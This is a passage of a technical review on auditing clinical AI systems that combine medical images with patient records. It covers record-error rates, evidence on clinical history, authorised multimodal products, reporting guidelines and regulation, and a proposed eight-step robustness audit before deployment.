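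The figure of 0.004%, or about 1 in 25,000, is a minimum because it includes only errors that someone noticed. The photographs made errors easier to notice, and the error rate among them was about six times as high. But that rate is based on only two errors, so the true one could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 1,100.

The radiotherapy clinic's 1% is harder to interpret because some of the 35 entries may have been mistyped numbers attached to the right patient's images, and because the clinic estimated its number of plans from the number of planning scans. The error persisted, with 36 cases in 2017, while wrong header fields fell from 7 to none and missing slices from 16 to 3.

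These differences matter more than the precision of any flip rate. Suppose a hospital performs 500,000 examinations a year, its model would get 80% of them right with the correct records, and using another patient's record makes half of those right answers wrong. If 1 in 25,000 examinations is paired with the wrong record, the model gives 8 extra wrong answers a year. If 1% are, it gives 2,000. A hospital therefore needs to count its own mismatched records to know its risk.

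Comparing patient identifiers doesn't catch every wrong-patient error. If a radiographer X-rays one patient under another patient's order, the image header and the record both carry the second patient's name, so the identifiers match. A photograph can reveal this error.

Other sources show that such faults happen but don't give a rate per examination. The photograph study cites 196 wrong-patient radiology errors that seriously harmed patients in Pennsylvania in 2009. *Radiology department, human factors and organizational perspectives* cites a survey of 606 reported incidents, in which incorrect identification caused 12% of the radiology incidents and 14% of the nuclear medicine incidents. These percentages are shares of reported incidents, so they would rise if staff reported fewer incidents of other kinds.

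Knox, in *Oral Abstracts*, describes an Australian hospital service that records hundreds of imaging errors a year, including wrong side markers, images in the wrong folder, the wrong body part and, at worst, the wrong patient. Staff correct these errors after the images have reached the archive. A clinician who opens the scan the next day may never see the mistake, but an AI system that reads each image on arrival will already have analysed the uncorrected image. The hospital would have to run the system again after every correction.

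None of these sources gives a separate rate for the wrong side or the wrong body part. They also don't cover faults in the text, such as notes copied forward from an earlier visit or problem lists that still include a disease the patient no longer has. To estimate how often these errors occur, an auditor would have to check a sample of local records by hand.

Missing fields are far more common than wrong-patient errors. Besides the missing tumour grades, 60 of the 1,271 breast cancer patients had no recorded ethnicity. Even in ADAPT, one of the clinical trials that supplied training cases for ArteraAI Breast, tumour size was missing for 859 of 4,475 patients (19%) and nodal stage, which describes spread to the lymph nodes, for 760 (17%). These are two of the model's three clinical inputs, and the summary doesn't describe how the developers handled the missing values.

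### What a clinical history does for human readers

Most records belong to the right patient, and the best argument for letting them influence a model comes from human readers. When Loy and Irwig (2004) set out to review the evidence in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, they described it as uncertain whether knowing the clinical history makes test readings more or less accurate.

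*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* covers 16 studies of accuracy. Three of them measured sensitivity and specificity, and sensitivity rose in all three:

| Study | Sensitivity, without → with history | Specificity, without → with history |
|---|---|---|
| Doubilet and Herman | 38% → 84% | No improvement |
| Sarwar and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 93% → 94% |
| Mullins and colleagues | 38% → 52% | 89% → 96% (CT), 95% → 98% (MRI) |

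A greater willingness to report disease may explain part of the 46-point jump in the first study, but it can't explain the results of the other two, where both measures improved. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, the figures from Sarwar and colleagues would mean 73 cases found instead of 67, and 54 false alarms instead of 63. Six further studies measured AUC and found improvements ranging from minimal to significant.

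The gain in accuracy from clinical information can also be small. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists read the same plain radiographs twice, five months apart, first without clinical information and then with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but familiarity with the images could account for some of that increase.

Clinical information also seems to help less experienced readers more. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, it helped a trainee more than it helped two experienced radiologists. This is weak evidence, because the study had only one trainee and few patients per tumour type, but it is what Bayes' rule would predict if trainees get less evidence from the image.

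A clinical history can also mislead radiologists. Health Imaging's *How does the availability of a thorough clinical history impact radiologists* reports on a paper by Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney, who describe the findings as mixed. In some studies, the history biased readers and increased false positives. Yapp and colleagues suggest anchoring as a possible cause, where a reader fixes on early information and adjusts too little to what comes later. For example, a radiologist who reads "suspected pneumonia" before opening the scan may mistake a harmless shadow for pneumonia.

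Even a measured gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the history improved the reading of the image. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* explains that simply comparing accuracy with and without prior information can make the information look helpful when it does harm. The history is itself evidence, so it can improve the final answer while making the reader see the image less accurately. The paper proposes combining the history with the reading on both sides of the comparison, using a reading made blind to the history on one side and a reading made with knowledge of it on the other.

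Suppose a radiologist has an AUC of 0.75 when she reads scans without the patient's history and 0.80 when she reads them with it. A statistical formula that combines the history with the readings she made without it reaches 0.84, but adding the history to the readings she made with it leaves the AUC at 0.80. In this example the history is useful, but it improves accuracy more when it is combined with her reading afterwards than when she sees it beforehand.

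The same comparison works for AI. Late fusion analyzes the image without the record, then adds the record, so it provides a baseline for a VLM that processes both at once. If the VLM is less accurate than an image-only reading combined with a simple record model, mixing the inputs earlier has reduced accuracy.

Boone and colleagues, who reviewed sources of bias in imaging studies, note that hiding the patient's history from readers protects against one kind of bias but makes a study less like daily practice, where doctors have the history. Testing clinical AI on images alone has the same benefit and drawback.

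### Models that benefit from the record

*Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of evidence on models. It reviews 432 papers on deep-learning models that combine data from different medical specialties. The combined models outperformed single-input ones by an average of 6.2 percentage points in AUC. The most common pairing was radiology with text, which in this review includes tables of laboratory results, but the average also covers other pairings, such as tissue slides with genetic data.

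Two examples compare an image model with the same kind of model plus clinical data. The AUC for predicting whether prostate cancer would spread within five years was 0.779 from tissue slides alone and 0.837 with clinical variables added. The AUC for predicting the course of COVID-19 in 2,282 patients from 13 medical centres was 0.770 from chest X-rays alone and 0.854 with clinical and laboratory data added. The COVID-19 model took its image features from an X-ray product that already had European approval. It added the patient's clinical and laboratory data only after that product had analysed the image, so a wrong laboratory value could change the prognosis but not the X-ray reading.

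As with other comparisons published by developers, the average gain probably overstates what a hospital would see. Few of the studies tested their models on data from another institution. Only 3 of the 20 cardiovascular studies, 2 of the 11 on the urinary system, and none of the 9 on muscles and bones did. Most of the 432 studies also excluded patients with a missing input.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns diagnosis or prognosis, where the record is legitimate evidence. It justifies using the record for those answers, so an audit shouldn't reward a model for ignoring the record. It doesn't show that the record helps models describe an image more accurately. Results on the photographs that Banerjee and colleagues paired with radiographs provided no evidence that context helped models tell real signs from lookalikes.

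### Which authorised systems combine images and records

Schouten and colleagues also searched 950 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices and 213 in a register of products with European approval (the CE mark). They found no deep-learning system that met their definition of multimodal. They searched automatically for "multimodal" or "multi-modal" in the FDA's summaries and in published validation studies, which they could retrieve for only 132 of the 213 European products. The search would have missed a product that combined images with clinical data but was described in other terms.

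ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised on 31 July 2025, estimates ten-year risks from slide images alone, although its maker, Artera, describes itself as a developer of multimodal cancer tests. FDA's decision summary states that any clinical data a user enters into the web portal "are not used as an input". The software does print those data in its report, so a doctor who sees a patient's blood results next to the risk score could easily assume that the score takes them into account.

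A laboratory test with almost the same name, the ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay, does combine slide images with the patient's age, tumour stage and PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Sectra's *ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay*, a page in a marketplace for pathology software, lists the test as having a CE mark. According to Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC, 2025), earlier versions also used the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of the tumour, but the developers later removed it from the part that estimates prognosis. An auditor therefore can't rely on a product's name or an older paper to find out which record fields the model receives.

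ArteraAI Breast, an FDA-cleared system, combines slides from the removed tumour with the patient's age, tumour size and nodal status, which a physician provides. In a retrospective study of 1,271 patients, cancer had spread within ten years in an estimated 16.6% of those it labelled high-risk and 2.8% of those it labelled low-risk.

This is good evidence that the combined score separates patients, but the FDA summary doesn't compare it with a score based on the three clinical values alone. Tumour size and nodal status are standard guides to prognosis, so the slides might add a lot or very little.

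The summary does include a thorough test of whether repeat scans change the result. Laboratories at three sites scanned 50 samples on five separate days, which gave 15 scans of each sample per scanner model. All 15 scans led to the same risk group for 47 samples on one scanner model and 48 on the other. The samples whose risk group changed had scores close to the cut-off of 30.

The summary reports no equivalent test for the record, such as changing the nodal status while keeping the slides the same. A unit error would be an obvious case to include, because the summary gives tumour size in centimetres for the training patients and in millimetres for the validation patients. Someone who mixed up the two would enter a size ten times too large or too small.

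The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was ArteraAI Prostate, which reads only images. ArteraAI Breast also uses clinical variables, but the comparison lists the two devices' inputs under similarities, with "AI-based image analysis plus clinical variables" opposite "AI-based image analysis". The listed differences are the type of cancer, the risk groups and the type of tissue sample. In its order for ArteraAI Prostate, FDA (2025) had defined the device type as software that analyses digital images, and ArteraAI Breast fell under the same regulation.

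Products that combine medical images with patient records are still rare. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's list of 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, describes each device's inputs in one line. Among those authorised up to 22 June, ArteraAI Breast is the only diagnostic or prognostic product whose description pairs a medical image with clinical variables, though such short descriptions could omit a minor input such as age. The list also includes a sepsis alarm that reads 115 values from the health record and a heart disease detector that combines an electrocardiogram with demographic data, so the FDA does authorise models that depend on the record.

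Newly cleared radiology products mostly analyze images rather than patient records. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes software, cleared in September 2026, that marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. The software uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model adapted to the task, but that doesn't imply it takes the patient record as input.

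Products that draft radiology reports are the closest to the VLMs in the experiments. Several have FDA breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product.

*Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reported that Cognita CXR received the designation in March 2026, apparently the first for generative AI in radiology. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported two more in June. Aidoc (2026) announced one for First Read, which drafts report text from chest radiographs, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reported another in November. A hospital considering buying such a product should ask whether the model also receives the referral note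 or earlier reports, because ordinary radiology reports often refer to both.

A system can also combine images with records outside the cleared product. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) announces clearances for two tools that analyse chest CT scans. The company adds that its wider platform uses several kinds of AI to understand imaging, clinical records and reports "as one picture". The clearances cover only the CT analyses, so they provide no evidence about how well the platform combines those results with the record. An audit therefore has to follow the data through to the output clinicians see.

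### What live use can reveal

Testing in live clinical practice has begun, though mainly for purposes other than auditing. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a generative model that drafted reports for all plain X-rays at one institution between November 2023 and April 2024. The researchers noted that nobody had yet published a prospective clinical evaluation of vision-language models for this task. Their main finding was that the drafts saved time. A draft that repeats the referral note can also save time, so the time saved doesn't show whether the model used the image, the record or both.

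A silent trial, in which the hospital runs the system on current patients but hides the output from the clinicians treating them, is a safer first step. Lu and Nemati came close to this with a prospective test of ventilator predictions, but the test was small, and they did not alter record fields to see how the predictions changed.

The fault rates above determine which faults a silent trial can detect. In a trial of 10,000 examinations, a fault that affects 16% of patients will appear about 1,600 times, enough to measure how the system handles it. Wrong-patient cases occur at a rate of 1 in 25,000, so the same trial has about a two-thirds chance of including none. Auditors therefore have to plant rare faults deliberately, as the experimenters did, but can observe common ones as they occur.

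A silent trial can't measure harm, because no clinician acts on the output. Harm can be measured in live use, but clinicians will correct some of the system's errors and may overlook others. The incident counts in this section come from general radiology and radiotherapy, and they include no error attributed to AI that combined an image with a record. This is weak evidence that such AI is safe, because few authorised systems combine the two, and a clinician who sees only a wrong answer may not suspect that the record caused it.

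It is also hard to tell from observation which input caused an error. Suppose a draft report wrongly describes pneumonia in a patient whose problem list still includes a pneumonia that cleared up last year. The model may have copied the list, misread a faint shadow or produced the error by chance. Comparing patients with and without outdated lists would not identify the cause, because patients with long records tend to be older and sicker, so their scans are harder to read anyway.

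The hospital can find out with a paired test. It runs the case again with the old pneumonia deleted from the record, and also several times unchanged to see how much the output varies between identical runs. The hospital can do this only if it has kept the exact image, the version of the model that produced the draft, and a copy of the record as it was at the time, before any later corrections.

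## What reporting guidelines, regulators and professional bodies ask for

Some published guidance already covers the record-keeping that a paired test on a past case needs. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) recommends that every clinical AI tool keep a log of the data it used, its predictions and the clinicians' decisions. Neither *FUTURE-AI* nor the other guidelines below recommend the paired test itself, and whether their more general advice covers it is debatable.

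### Three guidelines with different purposes

*FUTURE-AI*, published in the *BMJ* in February 2025, contains 30 recommendations for building and running clinical AI that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 34 questions for judging studies of prediction models, 16 on developing the model and 18 on evaluating it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers should report about such studies. More than 240 people helped develop the list, which adds or changes 18 items from the 2015 version for ordinary diagnostic tests.

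None of the three is law, and they are not equally strict. A reviewer who answers "no" to a PROBAST+AI question may rate the study's results as unreliable, but a researcher can satisfy many STARD-AI items by stating what was done, even if it was done poorly.

Some of the items would catch problems described in earlier sections. Moons and colleagues ask whether every predictor would have been available at the time the model is meant to be used. A diagnosis code entered after the scan would not have been, and neither would a finished radiology report if the model is supposed to read the radiograph first. They also ask whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. This condition is not met if the radiologists who labelled the test set had read the referral note and the model reads the same note.

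*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has an item on whether the readers of the test had clinical information. The item suits a human radiologist, but when the reader is a VLM, a sensible answer would list the record fields in its prompt. A hospital would then know what information the model received, but not how that information affected its output.

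### Wang's mapping of the gaps

Wang (2026), in *What a Multimodal Result Establishes*, compared ten things an audit of a multimodal system might cover with every item in these three documents. The documents already have items for six of them. The seventh, whether the system still works when one input is missing, is only related to an item about something else. The documents have no items for the other three, which are removing each input to measure what it contributes, tracing a generated statement to its evidence, and handling two inputs that are each clear but contradict each other. According to Wang, all three gaps exist because none of the documents treats the individual input as a unit of analysis.

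The paper is a single-author viewpoint that Wang submitted to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on 2 September 2026, and open peer review runs until 30 October. The counts depend on Wang's choice of ten dimensions and reading of the items. The exact split of six, one and three matters less than whether each gap is real, which readers can check against the public wording of the three documents.

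| Dimension | Nearest existing items | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Working with an input missing | How the study handled missing data (Moons and colleagues; Sounderajah and colleagues) | What the system does for a patient with a gap |
| Removing each input | Stress tests under real-world variation (Lekadir and colleagues) | Which inputs the output depends on |
| Tracing a statement to its evidence | Logs of data and predictions; tests of whether explanations are correct (Lekadir and colleagues) | Whether a given sentence came from the image or the record |
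| Handling contradictions | Checks for missing values, out-of-range values and inconsistent units (Lekadir and colleagues) | Two valid inputs that disagree |

Wang is right about contradictions. The input checks in FUTURE-AI could catch a tumour size entered in millimetres instead of centimetres, the unit error that seems possible with ArteraAI Breast. They would not catch a record that lists a left wrist fracture when the radiograph shows a broken right wrist, because no value is missing or out of range and both inputs are in the correct format.

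There is also a gap in the guidance on testing models with inputs removed, although PROBAST+AI comes closer to filling it than Wang's single-cause explanation implies. It has a section on predictors, but the questions cover how and when the predictors were measured. A fusion model that ignored the radiograph completely could pass all 34 questions.

The gap in guidance on tracing statements is narrower than Wang suggests, but it still exists. Wang compares it with the existing items on traceability, which cover logs and the origin of datasets. The closest item in FUTURE-AI is under explainability, where developers should use computational methods to assess whether a tool's explanations are correct. For a draft report that describes a shadow in the left lung, a proper assessment would have to establish whether the description came from the image or from the referral note. But this recommendation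 is one of four out of 30 that the consortium did not rate as "highly recommended" for tools in clinical use, and it matters only if developers and users have decided that the tool needs explanations.

A study can satisfy the STARD-AI item on missing inputs by reporting that it excluded every patient without a radiograph. Lekadir and colleagues also want tools to detect missing values during use. This is useful, but a system can flag a missing laboratory result and still make a poor prediction without it.

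Wang also describes the three as the most recent deployment-facing documents, which is questionable. PROBAST+AI and STARD-AI are for judging and reporting studies, and in March 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published guidance on AI already in use. That guidance has the same gaps, so adding it would probably strengthen Wang's case.

PROBAST+AI is for judging studies, and STARD-AI is for reporting them. In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists published guidance on AI already in use. That guidance has the same gaps, so adding it would probably strengthen Wang's case.

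Wang proposes adding the missing items to the existing guidance. How much this would help depends on the document. The STARD-AI item on error analysis, bias and fairness applies only "if undertaken", and one research team left the space beside it blank in its completed checklist. This single case is little evidence of what researchers generally do, but it shows how easily a team can complete the checklist without doing the work.

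### Why the robustness advice is mostly about images

FUTURE-AI began with working groups from five European medical imaging projects, which used imaging as their common example. The consortium widened the scope to all healthcare AI only in its third round of feedback, and the examples still reflect the original focus on imaging. Those under robustness include operator fatigue, motion artefacts, sensor faults, and differences between scanners and imaging protocols. The suggested tests include blurred images and data from several manufacturers. None of the examples is a patient record that is wrong or contradicts the scan.

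The consortium also deliberately left out specific tests. After an early survey, it discarded the recommendations that drew strong criticism, particularly those that prescribed a method. The group settled two further disputes in later meetings. Many experts considered routine testing against adversarial attacks a matter for cybersecurity, and the group judged it impractical at scale to have third parties conduct the clinical evaluations. Because the experts avoided prescribing techniques for any recommendation, the lack of a named test for patient records is weak evidence that they thought record errors unimportant.

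### What regulators require

Regulators also use general wording. In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The eighth is that testing demonstrates "device performance during clinically relevant conditions". For a system that reads the patient record, those conditions include gaps and errors in the record. However, the principles are advisory and don't specify any test.

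According to Lekadir and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classes all healthcare AI tools as high-risk. These tools must meet requirements for safety, transparency and quality, and pass a conformity assessment. The requirements are broad and could cover tests of the patient record, but a manufacturer could also read them as covering only the image.

The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that a new EU law had postponed some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

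In Great Britain, regulations from 2024 strengthened manufacturers' duty to keep monitoring a device's performance after sale, in proportion to its risk. Separate regulations, in force since 1 October 2024, require healthcare providers to keep a list of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The list must include the company, brand name, current version and years of installation, but need not include which patient record fields the software receives.

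### Monitoring after deployment

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' advice for hospital departments, includes both British rules. The College recommends naming a person responsible for monitoring, comparing the AI's output with pathology results or patient outcomes where possible, and tracking how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. It also suggests starting with a silent trial, which it calls shadow mode. Departments should report adverse incidents to the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. These include events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so a wrong diagnosis caused by using another patient's record would qualify.

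The guidance covers AI devices for imaging and excludes large language model tools. A fusion model that combines a scan with laboratory values would be covered, but a VLM that drafts reports may not be, although the College wants staff training to include multimodal models. The World Health Organization issued guidance on multimodal models in 2024. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, it contains more than 40 recommendations and warns that these models can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

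Tracking disagreement can reveal some record faults. In an illustrative example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts a review of the affected cases. Suppose a new laboratory system starts leaving a field blank for 16% of patients, and this turns a quarter of the AI's right answers for those patients into wrong ones. Disagreement would rise from 3% to about 7%, which a department might well notice. If the field had been blank since the AI was installed, 7% would be the normal rate, with no rise to notice. Wrong-patient records at a rate of 1 in 25,000 would add at most 0.004 points to the disagreement rate.

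Looking for disagreement also misses mistakes that the AI and the radiologist share. For example, both might read "suspected pneumonia" in an outdated note and wrongly report pneumonia. The College accepts the radiologist's report as the reference standard when nothing better is available, and an audit that used it would count the AI as correct.

The College gives an example from breast screening of why updates need testing. At one site, a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women that the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. The AI had not changed, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded system fixed the problem.

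The second example is an update to software that measures lung nodules. An internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. They disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit used the logic of a paired test, because only the software version changed. The department learned that the update mattered, but the comparison doesn't show which version was right.

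Changes to the record system could have similar effects. A hospital might switch laboratory units, adopt a new referral form or start measuring lactate in every patient on admission, and a model that had learned from the old pattern could fail even though the images and the AI had not changed. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to be vigilant after changes to the AI, system updates, and new scanners or image-processing software. "System updates" could include the record system, and the College lists changes in referral pathways as a possible cause of drift. But the only changes mentioned in its suggested questions for suppliers are changes to the AI, new scanners and image-processing updates. None of the questions covers which record fields a product uses or what happens when one is wrong.

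### Whether general duties are enough

There is a reasonable case that no new items are needed. Lekadir and colleagues already tell developers to list the sources of variation that a tool will encounter in practice and test it under those conditions. Missing fields and wrong-patient records are known to occur, so a developer who follows this advice for a multimodal system should end up testing for both. General wording also stays useful longer than a fixed list. The original imaging groups would probably have listed scanners and artefacts, and a developer could now satisfy that list without testing how the tool handles patient records.

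The argument for naming these tests in guidelines is that developers rarely run them unprompted. Xian and colleagues found no robustness assessment for nearly a third of the models they examined, and most of the studies that Schouten and colleagues reviewed had excluded patients with a missing input. Much of this work predates the three guidelines, so it can't show that they have failed, but it does suggest that good intentions and broad principles were not enough to get developers to run the tests.

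The second argument is stronger in practice, because a manufacturer that has tested only image noise can plausibly claim to have met a general duty on robustness. A named item is most likely to change this where someone has to answer it, such as a reviewer using PROBAST+AI or a supplier seeking a sale. Hospitals can add questions about the record to the College's supplier list now, without waiting for the guideline groups or for 2028.

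## What an audit before deployment should require

A supplier can tell a hospital which record fields a product uses, but only tests can show how the product behaves when one of those fields is wrong. An audit that covers both images and records needs eight steps. The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, so the sequence as a whole is an inference, and nobody yet knows how much it would reduce harm to patients.

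| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use and list every field that reaches the model | Guidance on intended use; the field list is inferred |
| 2. Write down the expected response to each field | Methods for testing language software; their use here is inferred |
| 3. Measure baselines and rerun identical inputs | Experiments |
| 4. Change the record and keep the image | Experiments |
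| 5. Swap the image and keep the record | Experiments |
| 6. Remove and corrupt inputs | Experiments |
| 7. Insert records from the wrong patient | Experiments, mostly with easy mismatches |
| 8. Search for failing groups that nobody named in advance | One experiment, on models that read only images |

### Fields and expected responses

The statement of intended use should cover which patients the system is for, who acts on the output, and whether that output describes the image or draws a conclusion from all the data. The auditor then lists every field that reaches the model, along with its source and who can edit it.

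The supplier's documentation may be incomplete. Restrepo and colleagues point out that newer clinical systems search the patient's record and automatically add what they find to the prompt. The auditor should therefore save the exact input for a sample of real cases and compare it with the supplier's list. *MedQA-MM* recommends keeping a similar list of the fields that appear in the prompt for published test sets.

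Next, clinicians write down how the answer should respond to each field. For an invented VLM that drafts chest X-ray reports, part of the list might look like this:

| Field | Source and editors | "What does the image show?" | "Does the patient have pneumonia?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer | Scanner; service engineers | No change | No change |
| View | Scanner; radiographers | May change the reading of heart size | Little or no change |
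| White cell count | Laboratory system; laboratory staff | No change | More likely if raised |
| Referral note | Referring doctor | No change | More likely if it names pneumonia, depending on how often such notes are right |

Before anyone runs a test, two clinicians working separately should decide whether each field ought to change the answer, because a changed answer is easy to justify afterwards. Lotfinia and colleagues similarly fixed their three categories before running the opposite-label swap. If the clinicians disagree about a field, the auditor can still report how much it changes the answers, but has no firm basis for calling the change an error.

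### Baselines and reruns

An audit should compare the complete system with three baselines on the same cases: the image alone, the record alone, and a constant answer, such as "no" every time. The constant answer takes almost no work to test, yet on the pooled questions in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, it would have scored 52.0% with "no" every time, higher than two VLMs that had received the radiographs.

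Leaving out a single-input baseline can make a combined model look much better than it is. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies that compared multimodal clinical models with single-input ones. The combined model's average gain in AUC was 0.046 in studies that had fitted a separate model to every input and 0.080 in the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the paper also looked within 78 of the studies that had a model for every input. If those studies had left out their strongest single-input model, their average gain would have risen from 0.046 to 0.108. An estimated 46% of the studies from 2025 and 2026 had a model for every input, down from 69% in an earlier set.

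A hospital usually can't retrain a supplier's model, but it can run the product with one input removed. It can also fit a simple statistical model to the record fields as another record-only baseline. If the product barely outperforms that model, either the image adds little or the product uses it badly.

Each case also needs at least one identical rerun, because chance variation differs too much between systems to assume a figure. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) reran a test of 3,199 radiographs on hardware they controlled, and only one answer differed. The commercial model tested by Felizzi and colleagues changed 5% to 8% of its answers.

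The auditor should record the exact model version and count any outputs that the hospital's software can't interpret. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) identifies each model by its published revision code and reports that 13 of 27,702 responses were unreadable, a negligible share.

### Changing the record while the image stays the same

In the central test, the auditor changes one field in the patient record, keeps the image and compares the new answer with the expected response. This test needs two controls, a rerun of the unchanged input and a neutral edit, such as writing the same date in a different format. Saravi and colleagues found that removing two uninformative fields changed about as many answers as stating the patient's race and sex, which shows why a neutral edit is useful.

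The expected responses determine what counts as a failure. For an irrelevant field, the system fails if more answers change than in the controls. For a field whose proper use depends on how far it can be trusted, the auditor first needs to know how often local entries are right, which may mean checking a sample by hand. If the system can answer both questions in the list, the auditor should score them separately.

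The auditor should also note which answer the model switched to. In *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest radiographs with misleading context, false preliminary notes reversed 78.1% of the decisions that models had got right from the image alone. Across all the misleading texts, 74.6% of the switched answers matched the diagnosis that the text suggested, compared with 17.6% when the misleading context was visual. A hospital can act on this difference, because switches to a suggested diagnosis depend on what the record contains, while almost any addition to the prompt could disrupt the model more generally.

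### Swapping the image while the record stays the same

The auditor then replaces the image with another patient's, once from a patient with the same label and once from a patient with the opposite label. The original patient's record should stay in the prompt, because its presence can reduce how much a model uses the image.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured this effect in MedGemma-27B. They asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 radiographs, then replaced each radiograph with one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The swap changed 20.9% of the answers when the prompt left out the radiology report, but only 4.3% when it included the original report. Three other models showed the same pattern.

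Even those few changes did not follow the labels. In a version of the test with a slightly different prompt, the model changed 4.3% of its answers when the new image had a different label for the finding and 4.8% when the label was the same. The opposite-label swap alone would have suggested that the model made some use of the image, but comparing it with the same-label swap shows little evidence of that.

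The test had limits. The report was a radiologist's account of the original image, so the model was not clearly wrong to follow it, and a program had extracted the labels from the reports. The overall figures also combine findings with different results. For atelectasis, the swap changed slightly more answers with the report than without it, mainly because the model answered "yes" to nearly every atelectasis question without a report.

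If the supplier provides answer probabilities, the auditor should compare those as well. Adding the report moved the log-odds of "yes" by more than 0.5 in 32% of the trials, although it changed the answer in fewer than 5%. Such shifts can change the answer in borderline cases.

### Removing and corrupting inputs

Feng estimates that only 7% of the recent studies tested their model with an entire input missing, compared with 4% in the older set. In a deployment audit, the auditor should remove the input from the finished model without retraining it, because the hospital needs to know how the product it bought will behave when that input is missing.

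Average accuracy doesn't show whether anyone would notice the resulting errors. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, classify each new error by its distance from the decision cut-off. They used a model that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from an ultrasound and an electrocardiogram. A value of 40% or less indicates a type of heart failure. If τ is the cut-off, f is the model's estimate and κ is a margin that the auditor chooses, an error is silent when

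|f − τ| ≥ κ

and loud when the estimate is closer to the cut-off than that. Suppose a patient's true value is 35% and κ is 5 points. If the model estimates 43% when the ultrasound is missing, the answer is wrong but borderline, so a rule that sends borderline cases to a cardiologist would catch it. If it estimates 55%, the patient looks healthy and nothing prompts a second look.

In real patient data, removing the ultrasound nearly doubled the model's average error. Bui and colleagues have so far tested the split between loud and silent errors only on artificial data, where about a third of the new errors were silent. This test shows the calculation works, but not what share of new errors would be silent in a hospital.

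When auditors corrupt values in patient records, they should imitate mistakes that occur at the deployment site, such as a value entered in the wrong unit. In some checks, they should also shuffle the values among patients while keeping each patient's real pattern of filled and empty fields, to see whether the model relies on which tests doctors ordered.

### Records from the wrong patient

The auditor next attaches other patients' records to the images. Some mismatches should be obvious, such as a record of a knee injury attached to a chest radiograph. In others, the two patients should match in age, sex and body part imaged, with the same diagnosis in some pairs and different diagnoses in the rest.

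An audit should score detection and abstention separately. A system detects a mismatch if its output mentions that the image and the record may not belong together, and it abstains if it withholds the diagnosis. The model that Felizzi and colleagues tested often mentioned the mismatch but still gave a diagnosis. The auditor should also test the system with the output format that the hospital will use.

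Adding a warning to the prompt is unlikely to be enough. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues told MedGemma-27B that the report might be wrong or might not describe the image, swapping the image changed 1.5% of its answers, compared with 1.2% without the warning.

The test should also include correctly matched pairs, to measure false alarms. If 2 of the 50,000 studies a hospital performs each year are paired with the wrong record, even a 1% false-alarm rate would give staff about 500 false warnings a year. Software that compares patient identifiers should therefore be the main safeguard. The model's answers on the harder pairs show what will happen when the identifiers match but the image and record belong to different patients.

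### Searching for groups nobody thought to test

The tests so far depend on someone suspecting a fault. Slice discovery looks for failures without that suspicion, by grouping similar cases and finding groups (slices) with many errors. In February 2026, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended the method from images alone to images, reports and header data. It works in four steps:

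1. A model trained on medical images and text converts each image, its report and its header fields into encodings. The method joins these with equal weight and compresses them into a shorter list of numbers. Cases with similar content end up with similar numbers.
2. A clustering method called a Gaussian mixture model sorts the cases into groups. It considers how similar the cases are, what their true labels are and what the classifier predicted.
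3. For each group with many errors, the method compares the words in its reports and header data with those of correctly classified cases of the same class. Words that are much more common among the errors become candidate explanations.
4. The method checks whether each candidate word also matches the images in the failing group better than it matches the correctly classified images.

The sorting in step 2 gives each case a score for each group:

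score = P(group) × P(encoding | group) × [P(true label | group) × P(prediction | group)]^γ

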